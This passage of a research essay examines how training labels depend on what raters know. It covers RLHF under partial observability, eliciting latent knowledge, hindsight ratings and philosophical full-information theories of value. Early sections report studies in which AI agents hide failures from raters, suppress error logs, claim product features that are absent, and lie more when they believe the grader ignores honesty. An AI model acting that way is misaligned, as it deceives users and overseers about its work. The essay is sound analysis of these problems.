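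Lang and colleagues tested the theory by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices. They used two versions of the CUDA example and two of a similar one, in which the log shows nothing when NumPy, a Python package, installs successfully. Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four. With a trusting rater, the agent skipped installing NumPy, and with a distrustful one it printed a long log that the rater didn't want. When the researchers varied the penalties and beliefs, the CUDA agent changed its behaviour exactly where the formulas predicted, and the NumPy agent did so in all but four cases.

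These environments have only a few states, so the experiments check the algebra but reveal little about real raters. For evidence from people, Lang and Forré cite work in which models trained with RLHF misled evaluators with limited time or expertise into overrating how well the models had answered questions and programmed.

### Inferring values from mistaken approval

Lang and colleagues propose keeping the raters' labels but treating each one as a verdict on what the rater believed the agent did, and inferring the rater's values from that. Standard RLHF instead treats approval of a clean report as approval of whatever the agent did.

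In the job example, let v be the value of success and f the value of failure. The rater gives clean reports 8 and admitted failures −10. If designers know that the rater believes 90% of clean reports, they can write

0.9v + 0.1f = 8 and f = −10,

which gives v = 10. They can then score a concealed failure at −10, although the rater gave it 8. This works only if the reward model can see the full record during training, since it has to tell a concealed failure from a success.

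The calculation also assumes that a failure is equally bad whether or not the agent admits it. If concealment might matter in itself, a concealed failure needs its own value, h, which appears only in the equation 0.9v + 0.1h = 8. The intended values, v = 10 and h = −10, satisfy that equation, but so do v = 7 and h = 17. An agent trained on the second pair would learn to fail and hide it. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because every clean report gives the same equation.

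In general, the labels can't rule out a change to the return function that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the set of such changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If the set contains only zero, the labels determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, no learning method can identify it from the labels without further assumptions.

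The CUDA example is ambiguous, unlike the NumPy example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the rater's choices determine only an average value for the two possibilities. When the researchers built the simulated rater's beliefs into training, the agent found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed to find it in one of the two CUDA cases. The other was also ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the agent's success there to luck.

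Designers would know a real rater's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. In the job example, designers who assumed that raters believe 80% of clean reports would value a success at 12.5 instead of 10, but would still value a concealed failure at −10.

Even a rough estimate of raters' beliefs is hard to get, because beliefs differ from rater to rater and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of computer states. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) raises a similar objection, that modelling evaluators' beliefs requires either correct answers for the particular task or measurable beliefs. This makes the approach hard to apply to open-ended interactions.

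### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré make the rater's beliefs simpler to describe. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature i has a value w_i to the rater. If λ_i is how strongly the feature is present and ε_i is how strongly the rater believes it to be present, then

true return = Σ λ_i × w_i and apparent return = Σ ε_i × w_i.

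Suppose a rater gives valid code 5 points and also gives 5 to a valid program with a security flaw that the rater missed. These ratings don't show how bad flaws are, and a reward model that treats flaws as desirable would fit them. Now suppose the rater notices a flaw in another valid program and gives it −15. A flaw must then be worth −20, and designers can correct the first flawed program's score to −15 without asking the rater again.

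Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the features of everything the system might do are combinations of the features raters believed were present in the examples they saw. Raters can therefore often miss a flaw, as long as they sometimes notice it and the designers know when they did. In the job example, designers could show raters some reports alongside the full logs, so that raters can rate concealment separately.

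Designers rarely have a list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré also ask when a substitute for the true belief model is good enough. A substitute covers the true model if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model allows. If the substitute is also complete, any values that fit the ratings under the substitute give the correct return. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may have more.

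They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model, using its internal activity as the list of features. Designers would fit the values to the activity of a version of the model that matches the rater's understanding of the evidence, then apply those values to the model's activity when it processes the full record. To get the rater's version, they could show the model only what the rater saw, tell it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable copy from its training.

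Showing the model only the rater's evidence is the most promising of these approaches when the rater lacks information but not skill. It also worked for the role-playing models, whereas instructions to ignore knowledge worked only partly in the forecasting tests by Li and colleagues. Lang and Forré acknowledge that an instruction may change a model's answers without changing its internal activity. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal.

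### What a person would believe and what the model knows

Another approach is to ask the AI system what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best to them. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place.

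To predict the tampered video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Designers could train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases people can't follow.

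Two different reporters would pass that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into terms people use. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator works out whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but after undetectable tampering the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

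Mistaken labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches 990. The human simulator is the right model for predicting the verdicts of people like the 2018 volunteers, because it predicts J(q, E_seen). In the diamond case, however, it would hide what the owner needs to know. A direct translator supplies evidence that a rater can use to reach a better-informed verdict, rather than predicting the verdict itself.

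This worst-case argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describe one strategy that received an honourable mention. The strategy uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, and rewards reporters whose answers depend on which world is real. A human simulator gives the same answer in both. Giving different answers isn't enough, though, because a reporter that was wrong in both worlds would also do that.

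Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. Solutions are also difficult to test, because researchers need cases in which they know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers inferring beliefs from the actions of AI agents, which avoids some of the conceptual problems. But an agent's apparently deceptive behaviour often has several possible explanations, and it may be closer to a reflex than a strategy.

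### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

Developers can also wait until the consequences are visible before they ask for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight value, which is how well a person expects things to turn out, from hindsight value, which depends on how they do turn out. A chatbot can raise foresight value just by making someone too optimistic.

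They tested this with a shopping chatbot that had access to the features of three products. Customers couldn't see these features, so they had to ask the chatbot about what they needed, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

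Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate them. A simulated customer talked to the chatbot, made a decision, and learned whether the product met their requirement before rating the conversation. The chatbot can't raise its rating by distorting the customer's expectations, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it told the customer.

One small model trained on immediate ratings got an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true score of −0.71. It learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true score was 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the researchers simulated the outcomes with the chatbot's own, weaker model.

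Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
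| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, the two chatbots looked equally good to them, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Using the outcome to predict the first rating would be hindsight leakage, but the outcome is legitimate evidence here because the aim is to give advice that people will still approve of later.

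In the study, a chatbot that talked people out of a good purchase would have kept its rating, because people who bought nothing received no further information. The shopping task also has one clear outcome that comes quickly, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

Seeing outcomes only some of the time solves part of the problem. If half of the concealed failures of the agent that writes clean reports later become obvious, a rater who knows this and sees nothing go wrong becomes about 95% confident of success and rates the report at 8.9. Concealed failures then get −10 half the time and 8.9 the other half, averaging about −0.5. The agent again gets a higher rating by doing the work, because successes get 8.9. But concealing a failure still gets a higher average rating than admitting it, which gets −10. To reverse that,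 the rater would have to treat concealment as more than 18 points worse than an honest failure.

### Models that adapt to the grader

A system trained on predicted approval can also learn to respond to the grader directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this evaluator modelling, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to features of the evaluation, such as which signals seem to matter to the evaluator or whether its output will be used for training. According to the survey, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that explicitly tell the model about its training.

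*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes about its grader. The researchers gave opposite beliefs to copies of an earlier and a later training version of a model in OpenAI's o3 family. Some copies of each version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task although the company's leadership demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse.

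Beliefs about the grader had only a small effect on how often the earlier version broke an explicit promise, but a much larger effect on the later version. When the later version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, which measured how often the model fabricated reports. The evidence comes from one family of models, and the researchers say only that the later version's behaviour plausibly depends more on its beliefs about oversight. If they are right, a model that rarely lies in tests may lie more often when it believes the grader cares only about finished work.

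## Judgment under complete information

The shoppers in the chatbot experiment by Liang and colleagues rated the service again after learning one more fact, whether their purchase suited them. Some philosophers imagine adding facts until none are missing. They hold that a person's good, or even what is morally right, is whatever someone with all the facts would favour. Their theories are the most careful attempts to define a verdict under complete information, and designers who choose that verdict as a model's target also face the objections to these theories.

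### What each theory idealises

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth explains moral words through the reactions of an imaginary observer. Roughly, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or passion, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. The observer's knowledge can't include moral facts, because Firth uses the observer to say what those facts are. A model that predicted this observer's judgment would give the same answer no matter whose considered judgment it was meant to predict.

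Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) starts from an actual person instead. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt calls a thing good if it is rational to desire, meaning that the person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". The person does this without a therapist, by repeatedly and vividly bringing to mind whatever could affect a particular desire, drawing on logic, publicly accessible evidence and the science of the day.

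Murphy (1999) contrasts Brandt's "established facts" with the full information that other theories require. A smoker in 1930 could have gone through Brandt's procedure and still wanted cigarettes, because the decisive studies on lung cancer came later. Brandt's standard is therefore closer to findable evidence, since it includes only facts established by that date but allows for enormous effort in finding them.

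Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, drops the date limit. He imagines A+, an idealized version of a person A. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind and circumstances, and never errs in choosing means to ends. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

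Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that an extremely powerful AI should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, could think more quickly, had grown up further together, and "were more the people we wished we were". The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with a simpler case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should give him box B.

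The full proposal gives people much more than the one fact Fred needs. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, the AI predicts what people would want if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does, understood themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It then acts to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

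| Theory | Information | Reasoning | Character | Whose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | All nonmoral facts | Consistent, with unlimited imagination | Impartial and dispassionate | An observer's, the same for everyone |
| Brandt | Science and public evidence of the day | Logical, with vivid repetition | Changes only through facts and logic | The person's own |
| Railton | All facts about the person and the situation | Unlimited, with no errors about means | Changes only through facts and reasoning | The informed person's, as advice |
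| Yudkowsky | Everything the AI knows | As fast as the AI's | Closer to what people wish they were | Humanity's, where people agree |

None of the four changes only the person's information, so none quite defines J(q, E_full), which keeps the person's own way of reasoning. The difference can matter a good deal. Suppose Omar, who is 60, is deciding whether to leave the city for a seaside village. On what he knows now, he would say yes with probability 0.7. With all the facts and his present habits of reasoning, the probability would be 0.4. Flawless reasoning would then lower it to 0.3, and the patience he wishes he had would raise it to 0.6. A designer who compared only 0.7 with 0.6 would conclude that Omar's current judgment was nearly right, although the facts alone would probably have changed his mind.

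In practice, nobody could give Omar the facts and nothing else. If 10,000 documents bear on the move and he needs ten minutes for each, reading them would take him about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, and by the end he would have forgotten most of the early ones. For his verdict to take all of them into account, somebody would have to enlarge his memory or write him a summary. Enlarging his memory changes the person who is judging, and a summary raises a problem that Velleman found in Brandt's theory.

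### The same facts in a table and a photograph

People can represent the same facts in many ways, and Velleman objects that what a person wants may depend on the representation. Brandt asks people to represent the facts vividly, but that instruction doesn't pick out one representation. Omar could learn about winters in the village from a table of rainfall, a photograph of the empty seafront in January, or a neighbour's story about the week when the road flooded. All three may be accurate, but he may want to move after one and not after another.

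Some of these effects are mistakes. If a 10% yearly risk of flooding puts Omar off, but a 90% chance of staying dry each year doesn't, he has reacted differently to the same risk, and pointing this out might be enough to correct him. The photograph is a harder case because it makes him feel something about January that the table doesn't, and he can't use logic to decide how much weight that feeling deserves. Showing him every representation doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still chooses how many photographs to put beside each table.

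Dataset designers can test whether format affects people's judgments by giving the same facts to two randomly chosen groups in different formats. A large difference between the groups' verdicts would show that the labels partly depend on the format.

### Lives that one person can't compare

Part of what Omar doesn't know is what village life would feel like to him. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, largely because of facts of this kind. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarizes an argument that Sobel shares with Connie Rosati. In this argument, a fully informed person would have to know how events feel from within each possible life, and comparing those lives would require occupying conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do.

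Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains why choosing between lives differs from choosing between two flavours of ice cream. A person can taste liquorice and then peach without acquiring different tastes, but someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that they would have no independent personality left on which to base a preference.

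If the person lives the lives one after another, the earlier lives affect the later ones. Omar's first winter by the sea feels different if he has already spent forty years in a desert. Erasing his memory between lives removes this effect, but he has to recall all of them together at the end, which brings back the original difficulty.

Norlin thinks the argument shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He also suggests that Rosati (1995, *Full Information Accounts of the Good*) might have no objection to "full information" if it meant everything the person is capable of knowing.

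That version suits prediction better, because somebody could in principle give the person the evidence and ask for their verdict. It also keeps the limits that make the judgment recognisably the person's. According to Sobel, in a passage that Murphy quotes, the limitations that full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Its drawback is that the standard varies from person to person. Someone with little empathy can't take in how a decision feels to others, so on this definition their complete information excludes that evidence.

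### An example to copy or an adviser to consult

Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. That self would like to spend the evening on a hard problem, but this preference is very weak evidence of what would be a good evening for the labourer.

The objection works if the actual person is supposed to copy the informed self. Railton's theory instead treats the informed self as an adviser who takes account of the actual person's tastes and abilities. The two approaches can differ even about whether to seek more information. The informed self has no use for more, because there is none left to learn, but may well want the actual person to look for some.

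Designers would have to word their questions accordingly. Suppose Omar rents a cottage in the village for a year, and they then ask him for a better-informed verdict. If they ask "Do you want to stay?", he will answer for himself as he is now, and his answer will depend on friends he has made since he arrived. To get his advice for the man who was deciding whether to come, they could ask "Should you have come, given what you were like a year ago?"

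The adviser also needs some standard for giving advice. Shemmer points out that a man can want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often for purely selfish reasons. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, that would be evidence of a perverse wish to see the actual self suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for somebody, and the theory is supposed to define what is good for somebody.

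Shemmer's own requirement is that the advice be reasonable and that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could see why it is justified. Suppose the informed self converts to a religion, and the evidence permits conversion but doesn't require it. He can't advise the actual self to convert if that would be unreasonable from the actual self's point of view. Shemmer considers this the only workable reading of Railton but still thinks it conflicts with ordinary ideas of well-being.

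The circularity isn't a problem for a designer who is collecting labels, because that work doesn't require a definition of well-being. The designer can ask Omar to give the advice that would be best for his earlier self.

Rosati's other objection applies to advisers too. She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an informed adviser's wishes may not. In Norlin's illustration, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser must empathise with them. If the woman herself can't, her adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

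Rosati adds that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motives. Omar's wish to be more patient would then count, even though he isn't patient now. That seems right, but it leaves open how to weigh an ideal against the impatience it is meant to replace.

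Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, traces the problem with such theories to two intuitions that no single theory can accommodate. The motivational intuition is that if a person's good had nothing to do with their motives, it would be hard to see why they should take an interest in it. The epistemological intuition makes it attractive to appeal to what someone would want if they knew more. These intuitions conflict because learning can change motives. A little information mostly helps Omar pursue what he already wants, but a vast amount may give him entirely different wants.

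If there is no independent truth about Omar's good for the informed verdict to match, we need another reason to idealise. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) takes up this challenge and mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants a happy marriage, and this one would be miserable. Her case suggests that we idealise because more information lets a person's preference respond to the choice she actually faces. This is a good reason to tell people what their options are like. It doesn't justify making them think a thousand times faster or giving them a different character, so designers who want to predict a particular person's judgment should leave those changes out.

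### Facts settle, but tastes may not

Railton offers some hope that A+, the fully informed version of a person, has definite desires. We can often tell how one new fact would change what somebody wants, and a long series of such changes might lead to what they would want with full information. As he admits, this depends on a big assumption, that the order in which the person learns the facts makes no difference in the end.

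For a factual question, a sound reasoner can meet that condition. Suppose Omar wants to know whether his street will flood in the next ten years and begins with even odds. A council map triples the odds, and an engineer's report on a new sea wall halves them. The result is

1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, or odds of 3 to 2,

which is a probability of 60% in either order. If Omar reaches 70% after reading the map last, he has made a mistake, because the evidence supports 60%.

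His liking for the village may not work this way. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and each visit moves it halfway toward how that visit felt. A sunny week in June feels like 1, and a wet week in January feels like 0.

| Visits | After the first | After the second | After many alternating visits that end with the same season |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, then January | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.33 |
| January, then June | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.67 |

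Omar has seen both seasons in each row, but he would lean against moving in one case and toward it in the other. More visits don't help, because his verdict keeps swinging between one-third and two-thirds. If he weighed every visit equally, the average would settle at one half. But the weather gives him no reason to weigh them equally, and treating the latest experience as the truest isn't an arithmetical error.

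Judgments on factual questions can also converge on the true answer as evidence accumulates. If each of ten independent surveys favours the true answer by two to one, together they favour it by 1,024 to one. Complete information about a past event includes a direct record of what happened. The truth is then a reasonable label for J(q, E_full), wrong only for people who would misread or reject even conclusive records.

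Learning more won't necessarily bring a person's values to a definite endpoint. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, would end up empty. Teaching the hunter-gatherer everything the scientist knows might clarify what he wanted, or replace his goals with interests he would have found absurd.

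Asking the informed person whether the process went well is a weak test. After ten years in the village, Omar might say that living there had taught him what matters, and after ten more years in the city he might say the same about the city. Some philosophers who are drawn to idealised accounts of value worry that even brainwashing could pass this test, since its victims might be grateful for it. Using Omar's own wishes to choose how to inform him also has problems. Relying on his present wishes exempts them from the scrutiny applied to everything else, and relying on his idealised wishes requires somebody to have already chosen a way of idealising him.

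Different routes might still lead to the same verdict, since these arguments don't prove otherwise. Even if the verdicts differ, they may agree on a great deal. Hardly any informed version of Omar would want a house that collapses in the first storm. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on this kind of partial agreement. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want humans not to be turned into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else.

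A predictor can estimate the probability of a verdict under several ways of informing the person. If eight ways all give a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, the answer is fairly robust. If four give 0.1 and four give 0.9, the average is 0.5, which matches none of the estimates. The average would also be 0.5 if every way left the person undecided, so designers should publish the range along with the average.

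### The drug that complete information never favours

A fully informed verdict can be definite and still be a bad guide for someone who lacks the information. In a well-known example from *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991), a physician must choose a treatment for a patient whose skin complaint is troublesome but not dangerous. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the physician can't tell which.

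She should obviously prescribe A. To put numbers on it, let a complete cure be worth 10, partial relief 8, and death −1,000.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Average value | Chance that a fully informed physician would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 | 50% |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 | 50% |

A fully informed physician would prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. The actual physician therefore knows for certain that she would not choose A with complete information, but A is still the right prescription.

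If designers use the fully informed choice as the label for many such cases, a physician who always prescribes A is marked wrong every time. One who tosses a coin between B and C is marked right in half the cases and kills the patients in the other half. A model that assigned 0% to A and 50% to each of the others would predict these labels as well as anyone can, but a system that acted on its most probable answer would prescribe B or C and kill half its patients.

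The target also leaves out the value of further inquiry. Suppose a laboratory test would identify the cure at a cost of 1. Testing and then prescribing the cure is worth 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than A is worth, so the physician should order the test. If the test cost 3, the total would be 7, and she should prescribe A without testing. A fully informed physician would never order the test to find out which drug works, even if it were free, because she would already know. Caution and research therefore count as errors under a complete-information label, even when the situation calls for them.

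Railton's adviser doesn't clearly avoid this problem. Lonnie-Plus uses his knowledge of the dehydration when he forms a wish for Lonnie, so by the same reasoning the physician's informed self would want her to prescribe the cure. If the adviser instead took the physician's place and forgot which drug is which, he would favour A, or the test if it was cheap, but that judgment would be based on the physician's own evidence.

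A better solution is to ask the informed judge how good each drug would be in each possible situation, instead of which drug to choose. The designers then average those values using the probabilities that the physician's evidence supports, which gives 8 for A and −495 for each of the others. This way, they use complete information to judge how good a cure or a death would be, but not how likely each one is.

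The averaging takes more work than the drug case suggests, since most choices have more than two possible situations. Fred Feldman (not the evidentialist Richard Feldman) uses Jackson's example in a paper about utilitarians who think their theory is impractical because nobody knows an act's actual consequences. He argues that they shouldn't turn to expected utility, the probability-weighted average, to fix this. A designer sometimes doesn't need exact values. In the drug case, any sensible figure for death gives the same prescription, so it doesn't matter whether the figure is −1,000 or −10,000.

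### Labels that nobody can supply

People's verdicts on the evidence they have seen are already recorded, and designers can commission verdicts on evidence people could find. But no one has ever given a verdict with complete information, and an outside observer can't give that verdict on a person's behalf.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign city and turns on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Observers could use David's present tastes to infer whether his idealised self would want him to go, but people who have never listened to music sometimes turn out to love it. They could instead use the tastes he would acquire with full information, but satisfying those tastes may not benefit David as he is now. If observers can't tell at all, Zhuang argues, Railton's account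 ends up resting on unexplained personal desires.

Zhuang criticizes Railton's claim to have explained value in terms of natural facts, and a designer doesn't need that claim. In practice, though, whoever writes the label for David still has to guess from his record or from other people's reactions, much as survey researchers do when they impute informed opinions.

The facts that explain an idealised preference are sometimes easier to observe than the preference itself. Railton holds that Lonnie's physical condition and circumstances explain what Lonnie-Plus would want, not the other way round. He compares this with radioactive decay, where an ideally informed person would give an event a one-in-five chance because the physical chance is one in five. A doctor who measures Lonnie's dehydration therefore has good evidence for the label without imagining Lonnie-Plus. This works because nearly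 everybody who is ill wants to recover, but a doctor could not work out from a similar measurement whether Omar should live by the sea.

Another proxy is how people feel after they act. Railton expects people to be more satisfied when they want what is good for them. Tad, a second traveller in the same condition as Lonnie, drinks clear liquids and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. A later report of satisfaction is fairly good evidence for a choice of drink or television, but much weaker evidence for a choice that changes the person. If people who moved to the village and people who stayed in the city both rate their lives at 8 out of 10, each group may have grown to like what it chose.

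The most direct proxy is to keep giving the deliberator evidence until the verdict stops changing. But a verdict can hold steady for a while and then change again. In the example from Evans's slides, Alice's estimate of Romney's claim changed little between five and nine minutes but had dropped to zero by the end of her research.

Extra evidence can move a person's verdict further from the one they would reach with complete information. In the audit example, reading the favourable press coverage might raise a person's verdict from 0.7 to 0.8, although complete information would lower it to 0.1.

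Giving people a great deal of evidence also changes them. Railton calls this a measurement problem, because supplying the information may disturb the psychology being measured. Designers can check for this by asking the deliberator unrelated questions before and after. If Omar spends months reading about coastal life and then answers differently about friendship, ambition and money, his new verdict on the village may owe as much to a change in him as to anything he learned about the village. That would matter little for a factual question such as the flood risk, because later floods can show whether his estimate was good.

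Proxies are more useful for finding errors than for confirming correct answers. Suppose Omar says yes because he believes the village has a hospital, then says no when he learns that it closed last year. His first answer depended on a false belief, which is strong evidence that it isn't the answer he would give with full information. His second answer may not be either, since a new clinic he doesn't know about could be opening in the spring.
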